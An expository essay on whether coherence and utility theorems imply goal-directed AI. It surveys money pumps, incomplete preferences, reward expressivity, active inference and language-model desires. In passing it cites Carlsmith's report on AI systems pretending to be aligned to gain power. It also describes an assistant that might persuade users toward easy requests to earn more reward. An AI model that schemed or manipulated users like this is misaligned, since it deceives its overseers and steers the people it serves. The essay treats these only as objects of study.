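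*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows that any policy that fixes an action for every possible history maximises some utility function. The function gives one point each time the agent does what the policy prescribes, and nothing otherwise. Over three steps, an agent that follows the policy scores 3, and one that departs from it scores less. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, but it doesn't seem to have a goal. So we can't infer that something has a goal from the fact that it maximises a utility function.

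The construction works for a coin-tossing robot only in hindsight. Before the tosses, the robot had a one in eight chance of producing left, right, right, whereas an agent aiming at that history would have been certain to produce it. Judged in advance, tossing a coin at every step is optimal only if all eight histories are equally good, meaning the utility function is constant.

A constant function and Shah's function fail in different ways. A policy for three steps has to choose left or right in seven situations: the start, two after the first twitch and four after the second. This gives 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. All of them are optimal under a constant function, but only the 16 that produce left, right, right are optimal under Shah's function, which singles out that history. Shah's function rules out the other 112 only because someone chose it to fit what the robot had already done,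 and neither function would have helped anyone predict the first twitch.

This doesn't make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and someone who observes only one history never sees the agent choose between lotteries. In Shah's view, the theorem shows how an agent should act if it already has probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. It constrains behaviour little when each outcome is an entire history of the universe, because almost any behaviour is then compatible with some ranking.

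Shah argues that a twitching robot could contain an excellent model of the world, with nothing connecting the model to its movements. This answers the objection that such a robot is too stupid to matter. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and the original argument was supposed to need only the premise that the agent is intelligent.

Shah makes a related point about the fear that an AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others could mistakenly give 1 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe. It would be slightly wrong, but nothing terrible would follow. The fear makes sense for a system that has a goal and is wrong about an important concept in that goal.

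### States and histories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) examines what "outcome" has to mean for the argument to work. He imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where the trip began. But if outcomes are whole histories, the trip itself is part of the outcome, and the traveller may have paid for it because they like round trips.

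To call the traveller inconsistent, we therefore have to assume that the traveller's preferences are over states. Ngo finds several problems with this assumption. No theorem says that an agent must keep the same utility function over time, although Ngo accepts that a very capable machine would probably try to. The assumption also excludes some sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, but there may be no single moment that contains enough evidence to show whether this happened. Similarly, someone who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

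The third problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is older and remembers the journey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that most contemporary authors let consequences include any facts about a person's situation that matter to her. If small differences can matter as much as large ones, the traveller has never faced the same choice twice, and preferences over states rule out as little behaviour as preferences over histories do.

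We usually ignore such differences because we know roughly what people care about. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement. In a later note, Ngo stood by the broad argument but was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful.

The same difficulty affects Jack. He may enjoy exchanging boats, in which case he paid £150 for an afternoon's entertainment. We could test this by offering him the same three exchanges with a different dealer, or by showing him his bank statement and seeing whether he is dismayed. Either test would give us evidence about what he wants, which we can't get from the definition of a money pump.

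It may even be useful for a machine to have preferences about its actions as well as their results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading program that copies a profit-seeking trader whenever the trader would do something legal, and otherwise makes no trade. We can assign a utility of 1 to following this rule and 0 to breaking it, so the program maximises a utility function even though it won't break the law for profit. The essay argues that what matters is which systems are easiest to train and which ones people will choose to deploy. It concedes that systems that care only about results have an advantage in training, since a developer can check a trader's profit every day but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. Similarly, the philosopher Adam Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working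 out what goals, if any, an advanced system is likely to have is sometimes more important than modelling how it decides.

### Which utility functions describe a goal

One reply to Shah is that we should ignore utility functions as contrived as the twitching robot's. Shah accepts a version of this. If a system contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, the function must be fairly simple, and Shah expects such a system to pursue a goal most of the time. But people have goals, and hardly anyone thinks they contain such a function, so containing one can't be necessary for having a goal.

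Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. Under this test, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. A program could predict the robot's behaviour by printing the list of twitches. A program that modelled the robot as a maximiser would be longer, because it would have to specify which history had a utility of 1 and then work out which twitches lead to it.

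The robot fails this test however long it twitches. Listing n random twitches takes n bits, and so does a utility function that singles out that one history from the 2ⁿ possible ones. The program that uses the utility function also needs a planner, so it is longer than the list and predicts nothing more. A chess program passes because a short description of winning, combined with the rules of chess, helps predict its moves in an enormous number of games.

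This is a better use of utility functions, but it has the same problems that Orseau and colleagues faced when they compared agents with devices. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Fernandez points out that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enough to decide a borderline case such as the thermostat. In Fernandez's second version of the test, a system *seems* goal-directed to somebody if treating it as a maximiser is that person's best way of predicting it. One reader objected that this is too broad, since many people have no better way of predicting their laptops. Another noted that checking whether a system is best modelled as a maximiser may require working out what it will do, which would already show whether it would, say, deceive its users.

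Another proposal is to count only utility functions whose expected utility depends on which available action the agent takes. This excludes constant functions, and any function for a rock, which has no actions. It doesn't exclude the robot's function, because a single wrong twitch lowers the expected utility from 1 to 0. The requirement is useful only if we also restrict what the function can be about. If we assume that a bacterium needs sugar and doesn't care how it gets it, we can check whether it wastes any, and we might find that it does, but that result would depend largely on our assumption about sugar.

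The AI researcher Katja Grace gives a different kind of reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace argues that whether an agent is consistent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it. Grace imagines a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. If the assistant actually prefers better memberships and more money, but weighs the two differently each time, then it has a reason to change and its makers have a reason to change it, even though an observer could always say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

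Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we should expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, a conflict inside an agent can make some future behaviour more likely even if its past behaviour fits some utility function perfectly.

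Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also says that the pressure applies "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness", which a robot that merely twitches doesn't have. So Grace's argument can explain how an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue them more effectively, but not why an intelligent system must have goals at all.

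Grace's reply also depends on identifying an agent's actual preferences. Grace tentatively suggests looking for whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, but this again relies on behaviour. Outcome devaluation, the test psychologists gave the lever-pressing rats, is a more reliable way to find preferences that an observer didn't invent.

### Whether breaking the axioms means losing

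Shah accepted that agents who break the axioms must follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies this. He went through the theorems that AI researchers cite and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility and includes no claim about dominated strategies. The same is true of a similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

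Other theorems do concern losses. If a woman is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't, she may pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. She will pay £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Dutch book theorems, which generalise this example, restrict her beliefs but not her preferences. A comment on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists them and the complete class theorem among the real foundations of expected utility. By the complete class theorem, roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that rules nothing out. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

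Money-pump arguments need assumptions beyond those about preferences and exploitation, and Thornley thinks one of them is probably false. The dispute is about completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, as it would with one of two equal piles of banknotes. But she may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utilities, she would prefer the egg with the dollar, and if they had unequal utilities, she would have preferred one of them before the dollar was added.

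An agent with a gap could be exploited through a series of trades. Suppose the woman swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. In neither swap does she prefer what she gives up to what she gets, yet she ends up a dollar poorer. Her preferences allowed both swaps but didn't require either. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

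This rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires her to take C. That would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and with foresight she would not have turned A down. Jack, by contrast, has to refuse a boat that he strictly prefers to his own to get off his cycle.

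Thornley concludes that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences, and therefore little reason to expect them to maximise expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

### Replies to Thornley

Under Thornley's rule, the woman's choices depend on her past. She refuses a swap that a woman with an identical album who had never owned an egg might accept. Gustafsson's book includes an argument against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when one would now prefer to depart from it. Such objections seem weaker here than in Jack's case, because the woman has no preference that conflicts with her plan.

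Shah's argument also applies to the woman, whose choices depend on her past. If outcomes are whole histories, we can write down a utility function that she maximises, as we can for the robot. Thornley's claim that no utility function represents her preferences between eggs, albums and dollars can also be true, because Shah's claim is about how we can describe her movements, not what she prefers.

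John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preferences would follow dominated strategies or end up completing their preferences. Much depends on the rule such agents follow. A comment on *Why Not Subagents* examines a rule that accepts a swap only for something strictly better. Suppose the woman could swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under this rule she refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies if they choose between plans in a suitable way. A critic commenting on Petersen's article replied that such an agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, when it picks a plan. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a choice between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that someone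 who can't compare the two can still choose rationally over time.

The critic has a point about any single plan, because an observer who sees only what the woman does after deciding to keep the album may not be able to tell her from somebody with complete preferences. An observer who sees more of her choices may be able to. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, swaps it back, and then refuses to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she should have accepted. She might have wanted only the egg all along and made unnecessary swaps to get it, but that is less likely if she also swaps back and forth when she starts with the album.

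There is some evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed an experiment to identify choices that no model in several broad classes of complete preferences could explain. When people's choices didn't fit expected utility, these more flexible models often couldn't explain them either. Halevy and colleagues attribute the results to deliberate randomising, which people did because they were indifferent, were hedging or couldn't rank the options.

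Researchers can easily miss gaps in an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers who collect human preferences to train AI systems generally make people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. A utility function fitted to this data may rank every answer only because the questionnaire forced people to choose.

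Some defenders of expected utility use assumptions that don't mention money pumps. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) presents a result that behaviour maximises expected utility if and only if it meets four premises. One requires the agent's rule to cover every logically possible finite decision tree, and another requires that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable. If the result is right, an agent with a preferential gap must break at least one of the premises. The question is then whether a capable agent has to obey them. In the discussion of the post, one participant quotes the point that such arguments "don't say anything about the procedure by which you need to make your decisions".

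*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) shows that an agent can obey all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an act and another that is better in every state. Suppose the world could be in any of infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms then imply that each state has a probability of 0, although together the states have a probability of 1. Let one act have a utility of 0 in every state, and let another have a utility of 1/n in state n. The second act is better in every state. But for any N, the first N states together have a probability of 0, and in all the others the gain is at most 1/(N + 1). The expected gain is therefore at most 1/(N + 1) for every N, so it must be 0, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

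*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, presents the same kind of tie. The tie depends on having infinitely many states and on Savage's requirement that every set of states has a probability. It disappears if we restrict which sets have probabilities and require the probabilities of infinitely many non-overlapping events to add up in the usual way. Engineers generally use this restricted version, so the tie is much less of a problem for them than for anyone who relies on Savage's full axioms to rule out dominated choices.

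## Goals that do not fit a single fixed utility function

Someone can obey all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still have goals that a fixed ranking of outcomes describes badly. She may finish with a goal and forget it, or change her mind about what matters. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other models for such cases. A utility theorist can usually reply by describing the outcomes in more detail, which works better in some cases than in others.

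### Goals that can be finished

Once Nora has had her tea, she stops wanting it and does something else. A utility function has no such stopping point built in. Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if there is a cup of tea on Nora's desk at four o'clock and 0 otherwise. It puts a cup there at ten to four and is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. Going back to check would raise its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995, so it goes back.

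The utility theorist can reply that checking takes effort. If each check lowers the machine's utility by 0.01, the machine stays where it is. But it then stops because nothing more is worth the effort, whereas Nora stops because she has finished.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that people often "satisfice", meaning that they set a standard and take the first option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the ways people systematically fall short of maximising.

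It can be hard to tell a satisficer from a maximiser. Suppose the offers for a woman's house are spread evenly between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for each further offer costs her £2,000. She takes the first offer of at least £280,000, which is what she needs for her next home. A maximiser would do the same. With an offer of x thousand pounds in hand, the average gain from one more offer is (300 − x)²/200 thousand pounds, which equals the cost of waiting when x is 280. If waiting cost only £500, the maximiser would wait for at least £290,000, but the satisficer would still accept £280,000.

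The utility theorist could instead give every price of £280,000 or more the same utility. That explains why she stops waiting, but it also implies that she is indifferent between £280,000 and £300,000. If both offers arrived on the same morning, she would surely take the higher one.

### Decisions already made

Suppose a woman can take the nine o'clock or the ten o'clock train to Edinburgh, and they suit her equally well. On Monday she decides on the nine o'clock. The ten o'clock is still just as good, but she now sets her alarm and turns down an invitation to breakfast. On Bratman's account, her intention is a partial plan that settles which train to take. She still has to work out how to get to the station, and the plan rules out anything that conflicts with it. She would reconsider if there were a strike, but not without a reason.

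Thinking takes time, so a maximiser with little time would also avoid reopening settled questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour explanations of this kind, which treat apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and computing power. This explains why intentions are useful, but we still need to know her intention, not just her utilities, to predict which train she will catch.

### Rules about one's own conduct

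Some people refuse to lie even when one lie would stop two other people from lying. Someone who only wanted fewer lies would tell it. A utility theorist can explain the refusal by saying that the person gives their own lies an especially low utility, but then that person should lie today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow. If they refuse that too, their utility function has to single out the lie they would be telling now, and tomorrow it will have to single out a different one.

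Other rules limit a whole plan. Suppose a factory manager wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average emissions at or below 10 tonnes a day. Plan A earns £5,000 a day and emits 10 tonnes. Plan B earns £10,000 and emits 12. Closing the factory earns and emits nothing. She prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose she must toss a coin each morning and close on tails. Using A on heads earns an average of £2,500 a day and emits an average of 5 tonnes, while using B earns £5,000 and emits 6. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers B.

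This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no utility function represents her preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can break the axioms. A utility theorist might reply by charging her for each tonne or by forbidding more than 10 tonnes on any single day, but either change would give her a different goal. A charge high enough to make A better than B, more than £2,500 a tonne, would also make closing better than either. The daily limit would rule out B even with the coin.

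### Values that cannot be compared

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, and adding a small pay rise to one may not make her prefer it. Thornley discusses this kind of preferential gap.

We can instead give an agent a range of utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose she is choosing between staying, which scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, and moving, which scores 2 and 9. If freedom has weight w and security has weight 1 − w, staying is better when w is more than 0.5. If she is sure only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7, she has no preference. Raising the security of staying from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to about 0.45, which is within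 her range, so she still has no preference.

She may not have had a weight for each value until she chose, although the utility theorist can point out that she has to do one or the other and that some weight will fit whatever she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system that treats this missing weight as a ranking could steer people towards an outcome they do not yet prefer. They suggest modelling people as first judging options by each value separately, then weighing the values against one another where they can, and then deciding.

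### Goals that change on reflection

A student who plans to become a banker takes a philosophy course and ends up wanting to teach. Perhaps she wanted a satisfying life all along and has learned that teaching would give her one. If so, a fixed utility function and new information explain the change. Many changes of mind are probably like this.

But suppose she cares only about income when she enrols, and knows that the course tends to make people care less about it. If she were maximising income, she would avoid the course. If she takes it to find out whether money deserves so much of her attention, her present ranking of outcomes leaves out one of her motives. A utility theorist could add a desire for well-founded goals to the ranking. The student may well have that desire, but it doesn't rank banking against teaching until she has thought about what her goals should be. This fits the view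 of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

### What reward can express

Reinforcement learning uses a narrower model than utility theory does. It treats a system's goal as maximizing the expected total of its rewards. The reward is usually "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that accepting the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as reward, means leaving out goals that involve incomparable values.

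In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey. One example is to always move in the same direction across a grid, with any direction allowed.

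Another of their tasks has two situations and two actions, and Bob must choose a different action in each situation. Suppose Bob is a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ the rewards in the second. Whatever numbers Alice chooses,

(R₁ + B₂) + (B₁ + R₂) = (R₁ + R₂) + (B₁ + B₂).

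The left side adds up the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal. (If Bob discounts later rewards, the same argument works with the second room's rewards reduced.)

If Alice instead wants at least one red, a Markov reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable one. With a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue, the three acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1, and pressing blue twice earns 0. But Bob will now aim for two reds, although Alice doesn't mind whether he presses red once or twice. She can't make him indifferent among the acceptable policies, because any Markov reward that gave all three the same total would give pressing blue twice that total too.

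To see how common such failures are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly for environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly all conditions, rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

If Bob can remember which button he pressed last, that memory is part of his situation, and Alice can reward him for pressing the other colour. Similarly, a reward can express the goal of keeping a promise if the situation includes a record of the promise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that goals are rewards than it first appears, but the designer has to know in advance what the system should remember.

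Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions under which goals reduce to reward. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough, because the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises the history's utility. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also obey a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The utility function then has the form

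u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the rest counts after it. Suppose two futures differ in utility by 10. If the same step comes before both and its γ is 0.9, they now differ by 9. The step can shrink the difference, but it can't reverse it. Alice's task breaks this rule, because pressing blue next is better after red and worse after blue.

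A strong enough dislike of risk can also produce a goal that does not fit a single fixed utility function. Suppose a man receives 0 or 1 on the toss of a coin and then chooses 0 or 1 for himself. If he always chooses 1, his total averages 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. If he chooses the opposite of what he received, his total is always 1. He will choose the opposite if he would give up more than 2 units of average for each unit of variance removed, so his choice depends on the toss. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows when rewards can express such risk-sensitive goals, and goals with several objectives.

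A utility theorist can assign utilities to whole histories instead of using rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do this for AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. They then have to decide what a history is worth if it stops. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history first. The rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If stopping is worth 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward but keep stopping at 0, the values become −2 and −1/3, and the risky action is better. This shift changes the agent's preferences, which adding a constant to a utility function never does.

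### Goals as conditions, programs and concepts

Engineers who write planning programs usually state a goal as a logical condition, such as "the parcel is at number 12 and the vase is unbroken". The program then searches for actions that would make the condition true. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "until", so a goal can also require staying off the grass the whole way. Some researchers write goals as short programs that calculate a reward from everything that has happened so far.

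Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare these systems to languages, in which two sentences can differ in form but mean the same thing. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid. The form of a goal also affects how it combines with others. Suppose a rat knows two paths to a big cheese, the best one that passes a small blue cheese and the best one that passes a small pink cheese. If it averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before it plans.

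A utility theorist can assign 1 to every outcome that meets a condition and 0 to the rest. This captures which outcomes the agent is after but not how its goal is built from parts. However, a condition alone does not distinguish degrees of failure. If the condition is that a parcel arrives by noon, arriving at five past is as bad as being lost, so a courier should prefer a 1 per cent chance of delivering it by noon to the certainty of delivering it at five past. Utilities with values between 0 and 1 handle that kind of choice much better.

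Ngo has proposed stating an agent's goals in the agent's own concepts, whether these concern outcomes, rules or its own thinking. Hobbes's attempt to square the circle shows why this might help. No possible outcome contains a squared circle, so a utility function that assigned 1 to success would assign 0 to every possible outcome and give Hobbes no reason to try. Yet his goal was definite when stated in his own concepts. A utility theorist could assign utilities to outcomes as the agent conceives of them, including impossible ones, but that concedes most of Ngo's point. The harder problem is finding out which concepts a system has, especially if it is a neural network whose concepts nobody wrote down.

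### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent's goal as a probability distribution over observations, with higher probabilities for those the agent prefers. The agent tries to bring what it expects to observe close to this distribution. The surprise of an observation x is −ln g(x), where g(x) is its probability under the goal distribution. In an example from Levine, a creature assigns nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is therefore surprising, so the creature reaches for a coat.

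This is easy to translate into utilities. If we set

u = ln g(x₁) + ln g(x₂) + … + ln g(xₙ)

for a series of observations, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. We can also go the other way. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 describe Nora's preferences for tea, coffee and nothing as well as 10, 6 and 0 do. If we make each probability proportional to eᵘ, her goal distribution gives them about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

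So far this is only a change of notation. *Active Inference* (2026) also treats the log-probabilities as the agent's desires and keeps them separate from its beliefs. Calling a goal a prediction doesn't make it a belief, because a creature that is too cold at 35 degrees doesn't revise its goal distribution to match that temperature. The distribution has the same direction of fit as a shopping list, in that the agent acts to make the world match it.

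The full theory adds a second term. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest value of

expected surprise − expected information,

where the information is what the agent expects its observations to reveal about the state of the world. An ordinary maximiser values information only for its uses, but an active-inference agent values it directly.

This can change what the agent does. Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, and it can always tell which it feels. A coat is certain to keep it warm, and a blanket does so 9 times in 10. The coat has an expected surprise of about 0.11 and provides no information, because the creature already knows how it will feel. The blanket has an expected surprise of about 0.33 but also provides about 0.33 of information. Subtracting information from surprise gives the coat a score of 0.11 and the blanket a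 score of 0, so the creature chooses the blanket, which has the lower score. No utility function over warm and cold could make the blanket strictly better than both certain warmth and certain cold, because the expected utility of a mixture is never higher than that of its best outcome.

With this term, active inference is a rival to expected utility, but an unattractive one here unless the creature really wants to be cold a tenth of the time. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that the conflict disappears in the limit where the goal distribution is concentrated entirely on the most rewarding states. The agent then maximises expected reward and uses the extra term only to break ties, favouring actions that keep its options open. Even then, the standard method is guaranteed to find the best action only when planning one step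 ahead, though a newer recursive version works for any finite number of steps.

Researchers using active inference have to specify what the agent should prefer, much as designers have to choose a reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of specifying preferences for an agent navigating a grid. Adding intermediate goals gave the best performance overall, but agents with these goals learned less about how their actions affected the grid.

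### The case against preferences as a foundation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring many of these objections together in a criticism of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. They think the field mostly takes a "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of people's values and rationality as maximising preference satisfaction. Researchers who take this approach try to make AI systems satisfy the preferences of one or more people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and traces the approach to economists' practice of inferring what people value from what they choose.

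Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference alone doesn't show which values lie behind it. If a user prefers one answer to another, we don't know whether she likes it for being honest, kind or short, so we can't predict what she will prefer when an honest answer is unkind. A utility theorist can make honesty and kindness inputs to the function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such concepts are not simple features. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do. But a utility function can depend on a complicated calculation, so this objection seems weaker than the one about incomparable values.

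Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a different design for AI systems. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total. It then has a reason to persuade people to make easy requests. They would instead give the assistant complete preferences about how things go within a given sequence of requests, but no preferences between different sequences. It would try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it received. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

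### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Describing a system with a utility function suggests that one part of it contains the goal and the rest works out how to achieve it. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned in order to gain power, Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness. Such a system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and changing the goal in the slot redirects the engine, as changing the destination redirects a self-driving car. In "messy" goal-directedness, the behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger. For example, a man may not want a biscuit until he walks past the jar.

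Carlsmith admits that the distinction is not entirely clear and thinks it is a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do new tasks, but they also do a lot almost automatically. Reasoning everything out isn't always an advantage. A trader with good instincts about bonds will often do better than one who thinks through every trade, though the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrency.

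In a messy agent, goals and abilities can be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable men working on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and works there to earn money for animal charities, while Fred simply loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion distracts him and makes him gentler with the animals. If we modelled him as an engine that could pursue any goal we gave it, and gave it the goal of earning money for animal charities, we would expect him to do as well as Fred.

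A utility function is a good model when an agent's target is definite and stable and the agent trades off parts of that target at steady rates. It works for a chess program, and for Nora choosing between cafés, because a short function fitted to some of their choices will predict others. If the function needs a new detail for every exception, we can write it down only after seeing what the agent does. The man who won't lie and the student who isn't sure what to care about both want things, so wanting can't consist in having a fixed utility function, though such a function may summarise very well what somebody wants.

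## Whether language models want anything

Developers train a language model in two stages and don't directly enter a goal in either. In pretraining, a neural network receives the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how its parts affect one another, to make the token that came next more probable. After many such adjustments, often on trillions of words, the network is a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good replies and then make the kinds of replies that people rank highest more likely.

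In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for some sceptics' argument that a language model can't have any richer abilities or states because it only predicts the next word. The argument ignores post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped frogs for reproduction, but describing a frog only in those terms would leave out that it catches flies.

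A system can represent a good deal without seeming to want anything. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a simple program could then read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty or held a black or white piece, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activity for one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. But Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that the network plays out sequences of moves in search of a win.

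### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, because some of their internal states carry information about it, affect the models' output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selective training process. But nearly every theory of desire also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether language models have them.

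Some people doubt that language models want anything because the models only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that much human action now takes place in text, and that a person who could only type could still have desires. The doubt also applies to fewer and fewer systems. A coding agent, a language model with tools such as a code editor, can divide a task into parts, run tests and change its plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification.

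Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. One, that the user chooses the goal, seems weak, because a removal man who carries a piano upstairs at a customer's request still has the goal of getting it upstairs. Another, that the agents they discuss start each session with no memory of earlier ones, shows at most that their goals don't last long. A more serious one is that an agent's behaviour comes from its pretraining, its post-training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests, with no clear order of priority among them, so there may be no single set of desires that fits the result.

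According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin now takes a stricter view of desire, which distinguishes having desires from being an agent. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models don't meet this standard because their goals come from their designers. On this view, the removal man has desires because he has many other goals, which he acquired over a lifetime and can weigh against moving the piano.

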